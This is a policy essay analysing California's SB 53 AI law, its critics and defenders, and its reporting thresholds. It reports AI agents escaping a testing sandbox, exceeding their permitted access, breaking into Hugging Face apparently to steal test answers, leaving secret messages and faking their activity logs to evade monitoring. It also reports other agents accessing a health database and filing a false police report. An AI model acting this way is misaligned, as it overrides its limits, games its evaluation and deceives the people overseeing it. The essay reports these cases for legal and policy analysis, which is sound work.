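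Chris Lehane of OpenAI repeated the argument that his colleague Jason Kwon had made against SB 1047, that national rules work better than a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it endorsed SB 53 because it expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on any. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University, called the patchwork argument a distraction (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*). A year later Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, which supports Anthropic's decision not to wait.

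In an unsigned opinion, DeepLearning.AI called SB 53 better than SB 1047 but said it repeated the earlier bill's "major mistake" of burdening models instead of applications, the objection Ng had raised in 2024. That argument fits the July 2026 break-in badly, because the harm came from models still inside the company's laboratory, one of which nobody outside had ever used. Ng's side could reply that the test was a use of the models, and a careless one. But then a rule on uses could have restrained only the developer.

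Fei-Fei Li helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, but the group endorsed no bill, so her work there does not show that she supported the law.

### The complaint that disclosure proves too little

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but does not require them to prove that it prevents a catastrophe. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or prescribe any tests, and it does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that has failed the company's own tests.

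A developer could write that two employees will spend an afternoon asking each new model about nerve agents, and that it will release the model unless both object. If it then does so, it may well have complied with the law. A more careful company that promises six months of testing and stops after five breaks the law. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to promise much. The Stanford analysis is still slightly wrong about failed tests, because a company that promises not to release a dangerous model has to keep its promise.

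The analysis also notes that the maximum fine of $1 million may be trivial for companies of this size, and that people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and that office has hundreds of other priorities.

The analysis's historical comparisons are less convincing. A rule can help without solving the whole problem, so the 2008 crash doesn't show that financial disclosure failed, and continued obesity doesn't show that nutrition labels failed. To judge these rules, one would need to know what would have happened without them. The analysis also gives SB 53 an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles from a framework of 37, and the score mostly reflects which four were chosen. It contrasts SB 53 with the "defined safety tests" of SB 1047, but developers would have designed the tests under that bill too. SB 1047 did include an outside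 auditor and a general duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 lacks.

Ekbia thought SB 53 was perhaps the best anyone could hope for in a climate hostile to regulation. His main criticism was that it relies on the conscience of individual whistleblowers instead of holding companies liable for their failures. The whistleblower rules are also narrower than in earlier drafts. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that limited who qualifies. A law that depends so heavily on insiders has to protect those likely to notice something wrong. Some of them are contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

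### Why defenders wanted it anyway

Supporters answered that a state can't demand proof when nobody agrees on what counts as proof. Meta had used the lack of accepted tests as an argument against SB 1047. It is a better argument for SB 53, because researchers can compare the methods that the law makes companies publish.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case of this kind in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They describe a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policy and acting too late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, in line with the expert group's motto, "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

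One author has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project who had supported the veto of SB 1047, to OpenAI. Singer and colleagues have some criticisms, though. They want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build up its ability to assess models independently.

Defenders of the law also argue that it makes published promises enforceable. Two former employees said OpenAI released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. If so, it broke a rule that only OpenAI could enforce. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a safety framework must follow it and may not mislead the public about whether it does.

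### Published frameworks in the first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, an early test of the law. Fortune (2026) reported the dispute. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk but released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

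The case supports both sides. Without a published framework and a law behind it, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. But critics who worry about vague promises have good reason to cite the case, because OpenAI wrote the rule unclearly and then explained what it meant in the report on the model in dispute. A court asked to fine the company would first have to decide what the rule required.

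Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, provided they publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. SB 53 can make a company keep a promise while it is in effect and explain why it dropped one, but it can't stop the company from dropping it.

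In August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. This is partly because much of what the state collects under the law is confidential. Large developers have to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Of the documents the law requires, these might be the most relevant to a break-in by an unreleased model, but the public cannot find out whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned such a risk.

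### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and they escaped. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a testing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models found an unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the test answers. California later sued, alleging that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

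Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Whether he was right depends on the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury | No: nobody was hurt |
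| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No: the known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

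Only deception could have made the incident reportable. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the conditions for deception and doubted that the case met all of them.

**Did the models deceive OpenAI?** In July nobody outside the company could say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every means available to solve the task. Better evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks and had examined the incident with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see faking a log as anything but getting around monitoring, so this condition now looks satisfied.

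The law excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED read that as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports their reading, because "this behavior" means deception and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside the sandbox.

Arnold and Llerena considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the harm was so far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. One could reasonably argue that the incident did meet it, since SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and hundreds of agents had just done both at once. But almost any advance in model capabilities makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and a company's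 lawyers could argue that the word "materially" requires more than that.

Based on the evidence available by September, OpenAI probably should have reported the incident, though its lawyers could have defended a decision not to. Snow gave his opinion before METR and Redwood published theirs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the faked logs.

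If the agents had looked for their answers on a hospital's servers and disabled a system there, and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 15 days of discovering it. If it had found out while patients were still in danger, it would have had 24 hours to alert an authority. Whether the same sandbox escape had to be reported would therefore have depended largely on luck.

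Anthropic's four incidents that summer are further from qualifying under SB 53, because the company found no attempt at concealment. This is a problem for reliability critics in particular, because the only category that requires no harm covers models that deceive their developers, and these critics worry most about models that fail recklessly in plain view.

Arnold and Llerena object to the law's design more than to Snow's reading of it. A company often can't know whether an incident involved deception, or what it means for catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. Yet the law requires a report only after those questions are answered, and the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. They would have companies report anything unexpected that shows a security failure or advanced abilities in areas such as hacking. They would also give a state agency the power to investigate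 and to adjust the categories as people learn more. Their unanswered questions about the Hugging Face case included how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, and how long the company took to notice.

A broader definition wouldn't fix the last of these. The 15 days run from discovery, and OpenAI said it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

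### What SB 1047 might have changed

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, since SB 1047's 72-hour rule did not depend on anyone being hurt. He had an interest in saying so, because he was running for Congress and had been called a doomer for years. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was still strong.

It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin, who had helped promote the bill and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such losses of control. A yearly audit might have found a weak sandbox, but it might also have happened too early or too late to do so. The strongest evidence for audits is how limited the voluntary investigation was. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of events, although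 it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still wanted federal regulation. The letter against the bill had called its concerns hypothetical, but by the time Lofgren and Khanna spoke to Mission Local, models had attacked several real systems. Neither was committed to the view that nothing would go wrong.

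### Enforcement through older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, misleading the public about its precautions, and failing to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

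OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. No court has yet ruled on the suit's allegations.

SB 53 was meant to punish companies that break their own safety policies, yet the complaint's caption cites California's much older Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The remedies may explain the choice. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation but no court order. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta is also asking a judge to order OpenAI to change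 its practices and give up any profits it made from them. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order would matter much more than either fine.

Private groups have taken the same route. In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites examples including an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the false report happened as they describe, it is the sort of failure reliability critics have warned about for years, but it falls far below SB 53's reporting threshold.

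These suits weaken the claim that SB 53 makes promises enforceable, because the state could probably have sued OpenAI over misleading safety claims without the law. SB 53 may still help in court, because a published framework is a clear statement of what a company said it would do.

### Pressure to strengthen the law and to override it

OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects closer scrutiny anyway has reason to want its competitors under the same rules, so the request doesn't prove that OpenAI changed its mind. But the request does make it harder for other companies to claim that a stricter law would be unworkable.

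On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend what to do about mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, among other things, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier, had included both audits and shutdown. The recommendations were due on 16 November and were not yet public when Moses wrote. Two other state laws deal with auditors but don't require AI companies to hire any. One sets up a voluntary system of state-credentialed auditors, and the other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

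Meanwhile, federal officials have tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In November 2025 Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposing a preemption provision that Congress was considering for the annual defense bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month he and others objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into preempting state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The Justice Department also has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws, Moses notes.

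The most serious threat to SB 53 came from a June 2026 House draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 regulates developers, so it would clearly be blocked, while state rules on how hospitals or employers use AI might survive, depending on the wording. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a law would come close to what McCune and DeepLearning.AI asked for in 2025. A critic like Marcus, who wanted states to act first but hoped for a comprehensive federal law in the end, would be satisfied only if the federal rules were at least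 as strong.

None of these efforts had overridden SB 53 by early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC has fought each of them since December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast summarized its position in the headline *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect November's midterm elections to end the patchwork of state laws but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

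### What would count as success

A year without a catastrophe will not show that SB 53 works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without the law and 1 percent with it. The chance of a year with no catastrophe would then be 98 percent without the law and 99 percent with it, so one such year would be almost no evidence that the law works, even though the law had halved the risk. A reliability critic would need evidence about smaller, more frequent events.

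The most useful measure of SB 53 would be the share of serious incidents that companies disclose before a victim or a subpoena forces them to. If the attorney general's figures are right, OpenAI had made public about a third of the times it lost control of its agents during testing. A law that worked would bring that share close to 100 percent. The number of reports alone would mislead, because it could rise with more accidents or with more honest reporting. Measuring the share would require comparing companies' reports with what outside investigators find, and SB 53 does not guarantee those investigators access.

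Critics could test the frameworks by giving several of them to outside engineers, along with the records of a recent release, and seeing whether the engineers agree on whether the company kept its promises. If they couldn't agree, as OpenAI and the Midas Project could not, the promises would be too vague to enforce. It would be even better to find cases in which a framework changed a company's decision, such as by delaying a release or closing a hole in a sandbox before anything escaped. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate these cases, so they would need to provide dates and documents.

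Even excellent results on all of this would leave out most of what reliability critics care about. If the dosing chatbot described earlier killed six patients by recommending wrong doses, its developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody lost control of the model, it didn't deceive anyone in the law's sense, and six deaths are too few to meet the law's threshold. To learn whether AI was becoming safer in clinics, critics would need a count of wrong doses and of the patients they harmed, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to keep.
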